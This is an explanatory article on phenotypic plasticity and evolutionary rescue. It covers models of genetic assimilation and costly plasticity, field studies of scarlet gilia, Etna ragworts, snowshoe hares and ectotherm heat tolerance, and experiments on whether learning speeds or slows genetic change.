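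All this requires the new environment to reveal hidden genetic variation, which it may not do. Ashander and colleagues cite a study in which higher temperatures increased the genetic variance of great tits' breeding time about fourfold, and another in which low salinity increased the genetic variance of body size in stickleback fish about 38-fold. But they also cite reviews in which stressful or unfamiliar conditions reduced genetic variation as often as they increased it. Where variation falls, selection on the slope stays weak and plasticity should not surge. A small shift also reveals little variation, because the contribution of the slopes grows with the square of E. This might help explain why researchers found no selection for steeper slopes in the Dutch great tits, whose springs have warmed gradually.

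### Waddington's flies and genetic assimilation

The second phase is a partial form of genetic assimilation, in which a trait comes to develop without its cue. Conrad Waddington proposed the idea in 1942 and tested it on fruit flies in the 1950s. In one experiment, he heated pupae, and some grew into adults with a crossvein missing from their wings. He bred from those flies, heated their offspring and repeated the process over many generations. Eventually some unheated flies also lacked the vein.

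Waddington thought the same thing could happen in nature. Plasticity would help a population survive a change, and genes that produced the new trait without an environmental cue would then replace that plasticity. The idea became very influential, but Scheiner, Barfield and Holt argue in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV. Genetic assimilation, the Baldwin effect* (2017) that the fly experiments do not show a loss of plasticity.

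Their objection depends on Waddington's traits being all-or-nothing. Suppose that a fly loses the vein when some hidden quantity exceeds 10, that heat adds 4 to this quantity, and that a typical fly starts at 7. A heated fly reaches 11 and loses the vein, while an unheated fly stays at 7 and keeps it. If selection raises the starting value to 11, the vein is missing with or without heat, and the fly seems to have lost its plasticity. Yet heat still adds 4, so the slope is unchanged and only the intercept has evolved. Waddington used only two temperatures. To tell whether the slope or the intercept had evolved, he would have had to rear the flies at several more, some between those two and some outside them.

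Evidence from other animals is no clearer. Scheiner and colleagues know of no natural population shown to have undergone assimilation in Waddington's strict sense. The closest cases are populations, such as tiger snakes on islands, that have become less plastic after living for a long time with a new prey or predator. But the researchers who studied these populations did not measure genetic variation, selection or environmental variation, so something other than assimilation may have reduced plasticity. In a laboratory experiment on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis remanei*, selection for surviving heat shock reduced plasticity at the selected temperature but increased it at higher and lower ones. Assimilation should have reduced it at every temperature.

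### Following every individual

Lande's equations hold genetic variation constant, although a shrinking population under strong selection tends to lose it. Scheiner and colleagues avoided this assumption by simulating every individual and its genes. Each individual had ten genes that contributed directly to its trait, which set the intercept of its reaction norm, and ten whose effect depended on the environment, which set the slope. The further its trait was from the optimum, the less likely it was to survive to adulthood. At most 256 adults mated as females in each generation, and each had four offspring, whose genes could mutate.

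Scheiner and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations for each combination of settings. Each population spent 1,000 generations in a constant environment, then the optimum jumped by two to four times the width of the survival curve and stayed there for another 500 generations. When plasticity did not reduce fitness, it raised the chance of survival after a large shift, and it helped far more if the population was already somewhat plastic. Even an average slope of a fifth of the ideal at the time of the shift made a big difference. Almost all extinctions came within 20 generations of the shift. As in the worked example, plasticity made no difference after very small or very large shifts.

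In this constant environment, plasticity with no fitness penalty rose after the shift and stayed high. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XVII. Response to climate change* (Scheiner, Barfield and Holt, 2019) added random fluctuations before and after the shift to make the simulation more realistic. Over 2,000 generations of fluctuations before the shift, the populations evolved slopes that suited the reliability of their cue, about half the ideal when the correlation was 0.5. They were therefore more plastic when the shift came than populations from the constant environment, and many more of them survived. A history of fluctuating conditions can thus prepare a population for a shift well outside anything it has experienced.

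Both of Lande's phases appeared in the new simulations, but the second was much slower than in his equations. Plasticity often came close to its maximum within about 10 generations, while the return to its original level took up to 100,000. As steep slopes spread, the population lost most of its genetic variation in slope, and the return then depended on how fast new mutations arose. The only estimate of that rate Scheiner and colleagues found comes from *Daphnia pulex*, the water flea that grows neckteeth. Mutation produced about half as much variation in the plasticity of its traits as in the traits themselves.

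Few environments stay the same for 100,000 generations, and another shift would favour plasticity again. Scheiner and colleagues conclude that genetic assimilation is probably rare. This also means a species may be more plastic than its present environment warrants because it survived a large change long ago, so its plasticity today may be a poor guide to what selection currently favours.

### When plasticity is costly

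These results change considerably when plasticity itself reduces fitness. In the simulations, this penalty depended on an individual's genes for plasticity, whether or not those genes changed its trait. If these genes had only small effects on the trait, a population lost fitness to the penalty without getting much closer to the optimum, and it was more likely to die out than a population with no plasticity. If the genes had large effects, the benefit outweighed the penalty.

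Assimilation is also more likely when plasticity carries a fitness penalty. In the 2019 simulations, plasticity with a penalty peaked between 10 and 100 generations after the shift, then declined much faster than plasticity without one, as genes acting directly on the trait replaced it. Much of it was gone by generation 1,000. This sequence resembles Waddington's theory, in which plasticity rescues the population and is then replaced by fixed genetic change. But it requires the penalty to be large enough for selection to remove plasticity, and plasticity to be useful enough to have saved the population first.

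When plasticity carries a fitness penalty, a larger shift makes it more worthwhile because the population has more to gain from changing its trait. Scheiner and colleagues found the reverse when the optimum kept moving, since faster change forced populations to rely on more plasticity and incur a larger penalty. Plasticity let populations keep up with very fast change when it carried no penalty, but usually reduced their chance of survival when it did.

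In some of these runs, selection drove populations extinct by favouring plasticity. The optimum moved by 0.06 widths of the survival curve per generation, slowly enough for direct genetic change to keep up. More than 90% of populations survived when their plasticity genes had no effect on the trait. When those genes affected the trait, plasticity fell for the first 10 to 20 generations, because the environment had hardly changed and plasticity carried a fitness penalty with little benefit. Plasticity then rose steadily, and so did the penalty, until populations began to die out.

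Selection can favour a trait that destroys the population because it depends on which individuals do better than their neighbours in the current generation, not on what happens to the population later. The further the environment has moved, the more a slightly steeper slope shifts the trait, so differences in slope probably came to matter more to survival. Individuals with steeper slopes were closer to the optimum than their neighbours, so their genes spread even as the rising cost reduced everyone's survival. Biologists call this *evolutionary suicide*. Most earlier theoretical examples involved traits whose advantage depends on how common they are, unlike the slope in these simulations.

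These simulation results would be more worrying if there were more evidence that plasticity itself greatly reduces fitness in nature. Scheiner and colleagues suggest that such evidence may be scarce because selection has already removed harmful forms of plasticity and left those that do little harm under familiar conditions. If so, plasticity could still reduce fitness in an extreme environment, in ways no one has measured, because organisms would have to adjust further than they do now.

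### Cues that become unreliable

A sudden change may also alter how well a cue predicts later conditions. For example, the smell of predators might no longer be a good guide to danger in a lake with a new mix of species. Ashander and colleagues studied this by changing the average environment and the reliability of the cue at the same time. They started with 10,000 individuals and counted a population as effectively extinct if it fell below 100.

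They found that, for a given population and size of shift, the reliability of the cue in the new environment had to be above a critical level for evolutionary rescue to be likely. The reason lies in Lande's first phase, which closes the average mismatch by making the slope very steep. A steep slope magnifies errors in the cue. If the environment fluctuates with variance σ², and genetic change is too slow to follow the fluctuations, the variance of the mismatch is

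σ²·(B² + b² − 2Bbρ)

The last term is the benefit of responding to the cue, which grows with the cue's reliability ρ. The b² term is the penalty for responding to changes that turn out not to matter. In the table, B and σ² are 1, and the slopes are the same as in the illustration of Lande's phases.

| Slope b | Variance of the mismatch if ρ = 0.9 | Variance of the mismatch if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
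| 0, no plasticity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 0.94 | 0.19 | 1.13 |

The steep slope removes about four-fifths of the variance when the cue is reliable, but increases the variance when the cue is unreliable. By this formula, a slope makes fluctuations worse whenever ρ is below b/(2B), which is 0.47 for the steep slope. Because growth falls with the square of the mismatch, this variance reduces long-term growth even if the average trait matches the optimum. A population that survives the shift and adapts to the new average can therefore still die out.

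Two populations could look equally well adapted before the shift but benefit differently from more genetic variation in slope, depending on how plastic they already were. If a population's slope was shallow because its old cue was unreliable, this variation can save it from early extinction, provided the new cue is reliable. A population that was already highly plastic gains little from the variation, which can even slightly reduce its long-term growth if the new cue is unreliable.

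By contrast, Scheiner and colleagues found in 2019 that the reliability of the cue usually had little effect on survival, and that larger fluctuations made only a small difference when plasticity carried no fitness penalty.

Two differences between the simulations probably explain much of this. In those of Ashander and colleagues, populations could grow by at most 10% a generation, so even modest losses from fluctuations could push them into decline. In those of Scheiner and colleagues, every mated female had four offspring, so populations could withstand much larger losses. The reliability of their cue also stayed the same after the shift, so no population entered the new environment with a slope that had evolved for a more reliable cue. If this explanation is right, unreliable cues are most dangerous to species that breed slowly.

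### Nunney's contrary result

In 2015 the biologist Nunney argued that plasticity tends to harm a population in the long run even though it benefits individuals. He modelled an environment that kept changing in one direction, not one that shifted once. Each genotype did best in a particular environment, and plasticity widened the range of environments around that one in which the genotype could do well. Selection favoured plasticity as long as its drawbacks were not too large. But as plasticity spread, the long-term risk of extinction rose, unless very few genes controlled the trait.

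Scheiner and colleagues' 2017 paper says that plasticity increased survival in Nunney's model, but their 2019 paper correctly says that plasticity decreased survival.

The worked example is much simpler than Nunney's model, but it can show how such a conflict might arise. If the optimum moves by 0.33 units every generation and evolution closes 5% of the mismatch, as before, a population without plasticity settles 6.6 units from the optimum, where evolution keeps pace with the movement. Its growth rate is then about 0.06, so it survives.

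Now suppose a few animals can adjust by up to 6 units in either direction from the trait their genes would otherwise produce, which lowers their growth rate by 0.1. Their mismatch is only 0.6 and their growth rate is 0.40, so they quickly take over. But once every animal is plastic, there is little mismatch left for selection to act on, and genetic change almost stops. The genes fall further behind until the mismatch that plasticity cannot cover is again 6.6. Evolution then keeps pace as before, but plasticity still lowers every animal's growth rate, which is now −0.04, so the population slowly dies out. Selection continues to favour plasticity during this decline because an animal without it would be 12.6 units from the optimum, with a growth rate of about −1.1.

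Scheiner and colleagues replied in 2019 that Nunney reached this conclusion because plasticity in the model could not evolve and always fell short of the optimum. Plasticity did spread through Nunney's populations, so the first objection presumably means that the strength of the plastic response could not evolve. In their own simulations, the slope of the response could evolve. When plasticity carried no fitness penalty, surviving populations reached the ideal slope within 100 generations and then followed the optimum with almost no lag.

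This is a good reply if organisms can evolve a slope that matches the optimum and keep adjusting however far the environment moves. Scheiner and colleagues put no limit on the plastic response in their 2019 simulations, even though the optimum moved by as much as 200 times the width of the survival curve. They acknowledge that real organisms have limits, and that no environment will make a mouse grow as big as an elephant. They also expect real environments to change direction long before 1,000 generations, so some species might never reach those limits.

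If a species does reach them, Nunney's concern applies again. *Adaptive and nonadaptive plasticity in changing environments* describes simulations in which the plastic response levels off or reverses. Different genotypes then often produced the same trait, so individuals varied less in their traits than in their genes. Selection cannot favor one genotype over another when both produce the same trait, which is how plasticity slows genetic change in the example above. But this delay is dangerous only if the environment later moves beyond what plasticity can cover. In the example, the population died out because plasticity itself reduced fitness. Without that reduction, its eventual growth rate would have been the same as with no plasticity.

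## Two mountain plants inside and outside their familiar conditions

Scheiner and colleagues simulated plants and animals that could keep adjusting however far their environment changed. Biologists have tested how far two real mountain plants can adjust through plasticity. One is a Rocky Mountain wildflower that grows where the winter snow melts a little earlier each decade. The other is a ragwort that researchers moved up Mount Etna to an elevation where it does not normally grow.

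### Scarlet gilia and earlier snowmelt

Scarlet gilia, *Ipomopsis aggregata*, lives for two to more than twelve years as a low rosette of leaves, then flowers once, sets seed and dies. When the snow melts early, the plants suffer drought, fewer seedlings emerge and fewer plants survive. The species can hardly escape by spreading uphill, because its seeds rarely travel more than a metre. At that pace it would take 64 years to reach ground where the snow melts one day later, but snowmelt is coming a day earlier every five years.

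Campbell, Powers and Kipness (2025), in *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population*, modelled whether changes in a single leaf trait could save two small populations in Colorado, one of scarlet gilia and the other of natural hybrids between it and a close relative, *Ipomopsis tenuituba*. The trait is specific leaf area, a leaf's area divided by its dry mass. A low value means a thick leaf, which loses less water but also photosynthesises less.

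The model needed field estimates of selection, heritability and plasticity. Campbell and colleagues estimated selection from 12 years of data on which plants survived to flower. On average, selection shifted specific leaf area by 0.12 standard deviations towards thicker leaves, and it favoured thicker leaves in 19 of 24 combinations of site and year. Earlier fieldwork had estimated the trait's heritability at 0.10. To estimate plasticity, researchers had measured the same plants in several years, much as Vedder and colleagues did with great tits. Specific leaf area fell by 1.32 square centimetres per gram for each day earlier that the snow melted.

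Snowmelt comes one day earlier each generation (about five years), so plasticity lowers the trait by about 1.3 units in that time. Genetic change would lower it by only 0.59 units, even under the strongest selection in the 12 years.

Campbell and colleagues found no sign of an optimum leaf thickness within the range they observed. They therefore replaced the usual bell curve with a straight line:

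W = W₀·(1 + k·Δz)

Here W is average fitness, the factor by which the population multiplies each generation, and W₀ is its value before any evolution. Δz is the total change in specific leaf area, and k is the proportional change in fitness for each unit of that change.

In a simple version of the model, the climate jumps at once to permanent early snowmelt, with W₀ = 0.88 and k = −0.0061. For W to reach 1, specific leaf area has to fall by about 22 units, which takes about 38 generations at 0.59 units per generation. Under the strongest selection, a population of 200 shrinks to about 20 plants and then recovers. When Campbell and colleagues added chance births and deaths, four of ten such populations died out. With average selection, only about 10% survived.

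They then let snowmelt advance gradually, as it does in the field. They counted a population as extinct when it fell below two plants, since a plant cannot fertilise itself.

| Version of the gradual model | Hybrid population | Scarlet gilia population |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution or plasticity | Extinct in 2128 | Extinct around 2128 |
| Evolution only | Extinct in 2138 | Extinct around 2128 |
| Evolution and plasticity | Never below 10 plants, growing again from 2202 | Extinct |
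| Evolution and plasticity, with variable snowmelt and chance births and deaths | Rescued in 60% of runs | Extinct |

Evolution alone let the hybrids survive ten years longer. Evolution and plasticity together let them persist, and when snowmelt varied from year to year, they still had about a 60% chance of rescue. Without plasticity, they died out in every run. The 60% estimate is rough because Campbell and colleagues ran this version only ten times, and six successes in ten are consistent with a true chance of about 25% to almost 90%. The date of recovery was even less certain. The population grew from the start in some runs but kept shrinking until about 2300 in others.

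### Why plasticity saved only the hybrids

The scarlet gilia population is now growing and the hybrid population is declining, but the hybrids have better long-term prospects because they benefit much more from thicker leaves. In the model, the same increase in leaf thickness raises fitness roughly four times as much in the hybrids as in scarlet gilia at today's snowmelt dates. As the snow melts earlier, this effect grows in the hybrids and shrinks in scarlet gilia. Selection for thicker leaves in the scarlet gilia population disappears when snowmelt reaches the 125th day of the year, in about 2071, and then reverses. Scarlet gilia plants continue to thicken their leaves in response to early snowmelt but gain almost nothing from it.

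This contrast depends on how selection changes with snowmelt, which is hard to measure. The trend was statistically significant in scarlet gilia but not in the hybrids, so the growing benefit that rescues the hybrids in the model could be due to chance.

The model may also overestimate the benefit of plasticity. Its fitness figures for early snowmelt come from real plants, whose leaves presumably thickened in years when the snow melted early. If so, the baseline already includes some of that benefit, and the model counts it twice.

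Campbell and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their model assumes that plasticity carries no fitness penalty and continues linearly without limit. It also assumes that where selection favours thicker leaves, added thickness always increases fitness, although a very thick leaf would eventually photosynthesise too little. These assumptions matter less than they might because, in most cases, the hybrid populations began to grow again before their leaves became thicker than any measured in scarlet gilia.

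Considering one trait also leaves out changes in other traits that could help or harm the plants. Early snowmelt makes them produce smaller flowers with less nectar, which probably reduces pollination. But an older study of scarlet gilia suggested that natural selection on all traits together could raise fitness by 15% or more per generation, compared with 0.4% from leaves alone in the first generation of the model. That estimate was so imprecise that the true figure could be zero.

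### Ragworts moved along Mount Etna

Two closely related ragworts live on Mount Etna in Sicily. *Senecio chrysanthemifolius*, the lowland ragwort, has thin, deeply divided leaves and grows on disturbed ground, mostly below 1,000 metres. *Senecio aethnensis*, the highland ragwort, has thick, waxy, smooth-edged leaves and grows on lava above about 2,000 metres, where snow covers it in winter. They may have separated only about 150,000 years ago. Biologists can move each species into the other's habitat to see how its plastic response performs in conditions it did not evolve for, and compare it with the species that evolved for those conditions.

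In *Adaptive divergence generates distinct plastic responses in two closely related Senecio species*, Walter, Clark and colleagues (2022) took many cuttings from about 40 genotypes of each species so that they could grow the same genotype at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 metres. They followed 2,764 cuttings planted in 2017 and 2,036 planted in 2019.

Each species survived better in its own habitat than the other species did there. The highland ragwort died more often at all three lower sites, mostly in the first summer. The lowland ragwort survived reasonably well in the middle of the slope, and at 2,000 metres it died mainly after the winter snow.

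Their leaves changed in different ways too. Walter and colleagues combined several leaf traits and measured the angle between how a species' leaves changed in the other's habitat and how they would have had to change to resemble the native species. An angle of 0° would mean that plasticity moved the leaves straight towards the native form, and 90° that it brought them no closer. For the lowland ragwort at 2,000 metres the angle was 32–33°, so most of its response was towards the native form. For the highland ragwort at 500 metres it was 83–89°. The highland ragwort also lost about half its photosynthetic performance at the bottom of the slope, while the lowland ragwort's stayed much the same at every elevation.

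In a later experiment, researchers glued 19,232 seeds from about 100 families of each species to toothpicks and planted them at the same four heights. Walter, Monro and colleagues (2024) reported in *Environmental effects on genetic variance are likely to constrain adaptation* that the highland ragwort's leaves became less like the lowland form at 500 metres.

*Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance* (Walter, Monro and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 75% of the lowland seedlings that emerged at 500 metres grew to ten leaves, compared with 25% at 2,000 metres. Around 60% of highland seedlings reached that stage at every elevation, but fewer of them then survived the summer at low elevations. A plant that seems to cope with unfamiliar conditions early in life can therefore still die from them later.

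### Variation hidden at home

When a plastic response fails, it can expose genetic differences that had little effect before, as in Lande's model of a sudden shift. Walter, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden genetic variation in plasticity provides the potential for rapid adaptation*, looked for such differences in the lowland ragwort. They crossed wild plants to produce 314 genotypes and planted 8,149 cuttings at elevations of 500 metres, 1,500 metres (near the edge of the species' range) and 2,000 metres. They measured fitness by the number of flower heads.

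The plants flowered well at the two lower sites, but at 2,000 metres average flower production was 87% lower and genetic variance in relative fitness tripled. Relative fitness is a plant's output compared with the average, and natural selection depends on it. If one genotype produced 200 flowers at home and another 210, selection between them would be weak, because the second would have only a 5% advantage. If they produced 20 and 30 at 2,000 metres, the same gap of ten flowers would give the second a 50% advantage.

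Walter and colleagues predicted from this variance that selection would raise average fitness at 2,000 metres by 14% in the next generation. If that rate held, flower production would take about 16 generations to return to its level at home. The population could start growing before then, but Walter and colleagues warn that even the fittest genotypes may produce too few offspring to prevent extinction.

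The genotypes that did best at 2,000 metres reduced the number of indentations in their leaves more than other genotypes did, but their leaf area, specific leaf area and flavonols (pigments that protect against stress) were less plastic and stayed closer to their values at home. This complicates the earlier finding that the lowland ragwort's plasticity is helpful at that height. Its leaves do come to resemble the highland ragwort's, but for several traits the plants that changed least flowered most.

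These useful differences in plasticity would be hard to notice at 500 metres, where all genotypes do fairly well. Walter and colleagues also report that the genotypes with the most flowers at 2,000 metres tended to have the fewest at home. If this is right, the genotypes that could save the population after a large change stay rare because selection in ordinary conditions works against them.

However, the evidence that the fittest genotypes do badly at home is weak. The genetic correlation between flowering at the two heights was only −0.1, and its 90% interval was −0.76 to 0.49, which includes both a severe trade-off and no trade-off. In the seed experiment, lowland families that survived well at one height also tended to survive well at the others, with genetic correlations above 0.7. Flowering and seedling survival are different parts of fitness, so a trade-off could exist in one and not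 the other.

Genetic variation can stay hidden without any such trade-off. In the seed experiment, each species showed almost no genetic variance in survival in its own habitat and significantly more in the other's. This agrees with the 2023 result and extends it to a second species and to a change in the opposite direction.

Some of the hidden variation may be detectable in the native habitat. Families whose seedlings developed quickly there survived better in the unfamiliar habitat. Walter and colleagues suggest that slowing or speeding up development in unfamiliar conditions reduces survival, but less so in fast-developing genotypes. That would be the kind of harm that Scheiner and colleagues suspected might appear only in extreme environments. The experiment did not measure this harm directly, and the explanation rests on a correlation between families.

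More genetic variation also doesn't guarantee that a population has the variation it needs. When the highland ragwort grew at lower elevations, less than a quarter of the genetic variation in its leaves lay in the direction that selection favoured.

### Three ways for plasticity to fail

A plastic response can fail because it changes the trait in the wrong direction, because its cue stops predicting conditions, or because it reaches a limit. The water flea example from the start can show how much each failure matters. As before, the optimum rises by two units for each unit of environmental change (B = 2), and growth follows the same equation. The environment has moved four units.

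| Plastic response | Average trait | Mismatch x | Growth rate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the optimum (b = 2) | 8 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Stops at a ceiling of 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.02 |
| Does not occur, because the cue has not changed | 0 | 8 | −0.49 |
| Points the wrong way (b = −1) | −4 | 12 | −1.27 |

If plasticity shifts the trait in the wrong direction, the population loses about 72% of its members each generation, much more than it would without plasticity.

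The highland ragwort shows that a plant's response to new conditions can change a trait in the wrong direction. Its ancestors on the high lava faced little selection for a useful response to a Sicilian summer at 500 metres, so the response they had would not necessarily help there. The lowland ragwort has a similar problem with flavonol. Its leaves contain less at higher elevations, whereas the highland ragwort's contain more, and at 2,000 metres the lowland plants with more flavonol produced more flowers. Scarlet gilia's smaller flowers after early snowmelt may be another example.

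Unhelpful plastic responses may be common. Walter and colleagues cite a review of plant transplant experiments in which unhelpful responses outnumbered helpful ones. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* suggests that the edge of a species' range may often lie where its plastic responses no longer match the local optimum.

### Hares that change colour by the calendar

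Snowshoe hares are brown in summer and white in winter, and they use day length to time their moults. Day length used to be a good guide to snow. It hasn't changed, but in many places snow now arrives later and melts earlier, so white hares stand out against bare ground. *Global climate change and invariable photoperiods*, a review of such mismatches, reports that this has reduced the hares' survival by 7%.

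The hares can compensate only a little. Zimova, Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Snowshoe hares display limited phenotypic plasticity to mismatch in seasonal camouflage*, observed almost 200 hares at two sites in Montana. Moult timing was largely fixed at each site, responding only slightly to snow in spring, and the hares did not change their behaviour when their coats failed to match the ground. *Snow-mediated plasticity does not prevent camouflage mismatch* reports that when the snow melted early one spring, hares at one site began to moult almost three weeks earlier than they did the following year, but were still badly mismatched.

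Mountain hares in Japan show a similar difference between seasons. *Seasonal Coat Colour Moult and Mismatch in Ezo Mountain Hares* (2026) found that their spring moult depended on both snow and date, while their autumn moult depended mainly on date. Most of the coat colour mismatch occurred in autumn.

The damage varies from place to place. *Does coat colour influence survival?* used records from 1977 to 2020 for hares in the Yukon in north-western Canada. Hares with whiter coats in autumn survived the winter better, but whiteness in spring made no difference to summer survival. Autumn coats had become less white over the years, so the danger there may be that hares are too brown when the snow arrives. Day length can therefore be a misleading cue even where hares are not too white.

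Great tits are better protected from this kind of failure because they respond to temperature, which also affects the caterpillars they eat. The hares' cue does not change with the climate.

### How far heat tolerance can rise

Plasticity in heat tolerance can quickly fall short when conditions keep changing. Most fish, insects and other *ectotherms* (animals whose body temperature depends on their surroundings) can tolerate more heat after some time in warmer conditions, an adjustment called acclimation. To keep the same safety margin, an animal would have to raise its heat limit by one degree for every degree of warming.

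Real responses are much weaker. *High Capacity for Physiological Plasticity Occurs at a Slow Rate in Ectotherms* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that temperature limits shifted by a median of 0.24°C for each degree of acclimation. That median includes cold tolerance, which is more plastic, so the figure for heat tolerance alone is lower. *Heat limits scale with metabolism in ectothermic animals* (2025) likewise describes the rise in heat limits as marginal.

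With a response of 0.24, each degree of warming uses up only 0.76 degrees of the safety margin, so an animal with a margin of 3°C can withstand about 3.9°C of warming. If warming is steady, acclimation gives it about a third more time before it overheats. *Heat Tolerance and Its Plasticity in Freshwater and Marine Fishes* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for fish, using data on 569 species. The margin still runs out, but the extra time could let a population evolve.

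Acclimation may also be too slow for a sudden heatwave. The meta-analysis estimated a typical rate of 0.026 per hour. If acclimation slows steadily as it nears completion, half of the response takes about 27 hours and 95% takes almost five days, so an animal that reaches a lethal temperature on the first afternoon gets little benefit. *Limited capacity for rapid acclimation to marine heatwaves in coastal invertebrates* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after keeping coastal animals in water 5°C warmer than the control temperature.

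Heat tolerance has a physical limit. Williamson, Lu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Clustered warming tolerances and the nonlinear risks of biodiversity loss* that cell membranes may become unstable, and they note that in fish the heart and circulation can fail first. They also describe a trade-off in which species that already tolerate more heat tend to have less capacity to raise their limit further.

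Many species that live together have similar heat limits. Williamson and colleagues report that almost half of 45 dung beetle species in a forest in Borneo had a limit within half a degree of 39°C. Because plasticity helps the least heat-tolerant species most, it could bring species' limits even closer together. Warming would then take longer to do much visible harm, as in the projected collapse of the Wytham great tits, but more species would reach their limits at about the same time.

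## Guppies and fruit flies: whether plasticity speeds or slows genetic change

Once a plastic response reaches its limit, a population depends on genetic change, so it matters how much has already happened. Biologists have argued since the 1890s about whether plasticity slows or speeds up genetic change. Selection experiments on fruit flies and guppies have tested both views.

### The Bogert and Baldwin effects

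The *Bogert effect* is the idea that plasticity slows genetic change by reducing selection on genetic differences. It is named after Charles Bogert, who studied how lizards regulate their temperature. On a hot day, a lizard can keep its body near its ideal temperature by moving into the shade. Another lizard with genes for greater heat tolerance then has little advantage, so those genes hardly spread.

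In the *Baldwin effect*, plasticity promotes genetic change. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that animals able to learn or otherwise adjust would survive in a new environment, giving inherited variations in the same direction time to appear and spread. The descendants would seem to have inherited what their ancestors learned, although selection had produced the change. George Gaylord Simpson, who named the effect in 1953, doubted that it happened often. The effect can end in genetic assimilation, but it doesn't have to, because learning could speed up genetic change and still remain necessary.

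The rotifer experiment described earlier supports the part of Baldwin's idea that concerns survival. The dispute is mainly about whether plasticity makes the genes of a surviving population change faster or slower.

### When plasticity widens the differences between genotypes

Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007), in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection*, showed that plasticity speeds up genetic change if it widens the relative differences in fitness between genotypes and slows that change if it narrows them, because selection depends on relative fitness.

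Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, express this as a gain function:

g(x) = f_l(x)/f(x)

Here x is the genotype's innate trait value, f(x) is its fitness without learning and f_l(x) is its fitness with learning. If g rises towards the genotypes that selection favours, learning speeds up evolution. If g falls, learning slows it down, and if g is constant, learning makes no difference. The proof assumes that the whole population is on one slope of the fitness curve, with no valleys to cross.

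Suppose half of a population has genotype A and half has genotype B. Without learning, each A leaves 10 offspring and each B leaves 12.

| Effect of learning | Offspring of A | Offspring of B | Gain for A | Gain for B | B's share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 | 12 | – | – | 54.5% |
| Six more offspring each | 16 | 18 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 52.9% |
| Half as many again each | 15 | 18 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 54.5% |
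| Helps B more | 12 | 18 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 60.0% |

Giving both genotypes six extra offspring slows evolution, because B's lead of two offspring shrinks from 20% to 12.5%.

The condition explains why earlier models disagreed. In 1994 Papaj modelled insects that had to switch to a new host plant. The insects that started furthest from the ideal response gained the most from learning and largely caught up. With the settings Paenke and colleagues use as an illustration, a genotype with an innate response of 0.6, where 1 is ideal, has more than twice the fitness of one at 0.2 if neither can learn, but only about 1.4% higher fitness if both can.

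Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had found the opposite in 1987. In their simulation, an animal had high fitness only if all 20 of its genes had the right setting, and an animal with 19 right settings was no fitter than one with none. Selection therefore could not favor any animal until one got all 20 right by luck. Hinton and Nowlan then let some genes start undecided and gave each animal up to 1,000 guesses at their settings, with higher fitness for an earlier success. This learning let selection favor animals with more genes already set correctly, because they needed fewer guesses on average. On the simulation's fitness scale of 1 to 20, an animal with no wrong genes has an average fitness of about 1.3 if 15 genes are undecided, about 7.9 if ten are, and 19.4 if five are.

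The bell-shaped survival curve from the earlier examples gives Papaj's result, because a plastic response that moves every animal closer to the optimum by the same amount weakens selection. In the water flea example, suppose again that half of the trait's variance is heritable. Without plasticity, the mismatch is 8 and the population evolves by about 0.08 units in the first generation. With a plastic response of half the ideal slope, the mismatch is 4 and the population evolves by 0.04 units.

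A response in the wrong direction raises the mismatch to 12, and the population evolves by 0.12 units, three times as fast as the one with the helpful response. But the population also shrinks much faster, so evolving faster may not save it.

### Fruit flies that could learn which fruit to avoid

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested the effect of learning directly by selecting for the same choice of egg-laying site in female flies with and without an opportunity to learn.

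In each generation, Mery and Kawecki put 150 flies from each population in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. The flies laid eggs during three three-hour periods, with fresh dishes each time. To select for a preference for pineapple, the researchers bred the next generation only from eggs on the pineapple jelly, almost always from the third period. In other populations, they selected for a preference for orange in the same way. All the larvae grew up on the same cornmeal, so they could not acquire a taste for either fruit from their food.

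Half of the selected populations had a chance to learn. During the first period, the jelly that selection did not favour contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies and kills their larvae. A fly that remembered the taste would avoid that fruit three to six hours later, when the quinine was gone and its eggs counted. The other populations never encountered quinine, so only an innate preference could help them.

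After 23 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured the innate preference by testing flies from every population without quinine. Paenke and colleagues report the average share of eggs laid on the favoured fruit.

| Favoured fruit | At the start | Selected without learning | Selected with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning roughly doubled the genetic change towards pineapple, from 6 percentage points to 13, but cut the change towards orange from 14 points to 8. In a later review, *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, Kawecki calls the experiment the first direct evidence that learning can both speed up and slow down genetic change.

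The result for orange is more secure than the result for pineapple. An accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 wiped out 14 of the 39 remaining populations, leaving only four in each pineapple group. At generation 46, the effect of learning on orange preference was still clear. The effect on pineapple preference was no longer statistically significant in the third period alone, though it was when Mery and Kawecki combined the last two periods. All four populations with learning also laid a larger share of their eggs on pineapple (45–52%) than any of the four without it (41–43%). The populations without learning had returned to about where they started.

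The original flies showed no detectable ability to learn from quinine under these conditions, but by generation 46 both groups that had the opportunity to learn had evolved it. This was surprising because the best choice was the same in every generation, and biologists had usually expected learning to evolve where the best behaviour keeps changing. Papaj's model, however, had predicted this result for populations whose innate behaviour is still far from ideal.

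### Why the two fruits gave opposite results

According to Paenke and colleagues' condition, learning must have helped flies with a strong innate preference for the favoured fruit most when that fruit was pineapple, and least when it was orange. They suggest the difference arose because the populations started at different distances from the goal. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely visits the right one and so has little chance to discover that it is better, while a fly that already prefers the right fruit has little left to learn. Learning would then help flies with intermediate preferences most, so its benefit would rise as a population moved up from 42% and fall as it moved up from 58%.

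Simulated flies with such a gain function reproduced both results. But Paenke and colleagues placed the peak at 50% and adjusted the curve to be steep where evolution began, so the simulation shows only that the explanation could work. The curve also fits the pineapple populations imperfectly, because they reached 55% and it would have slowed their evolution beyond 50%.

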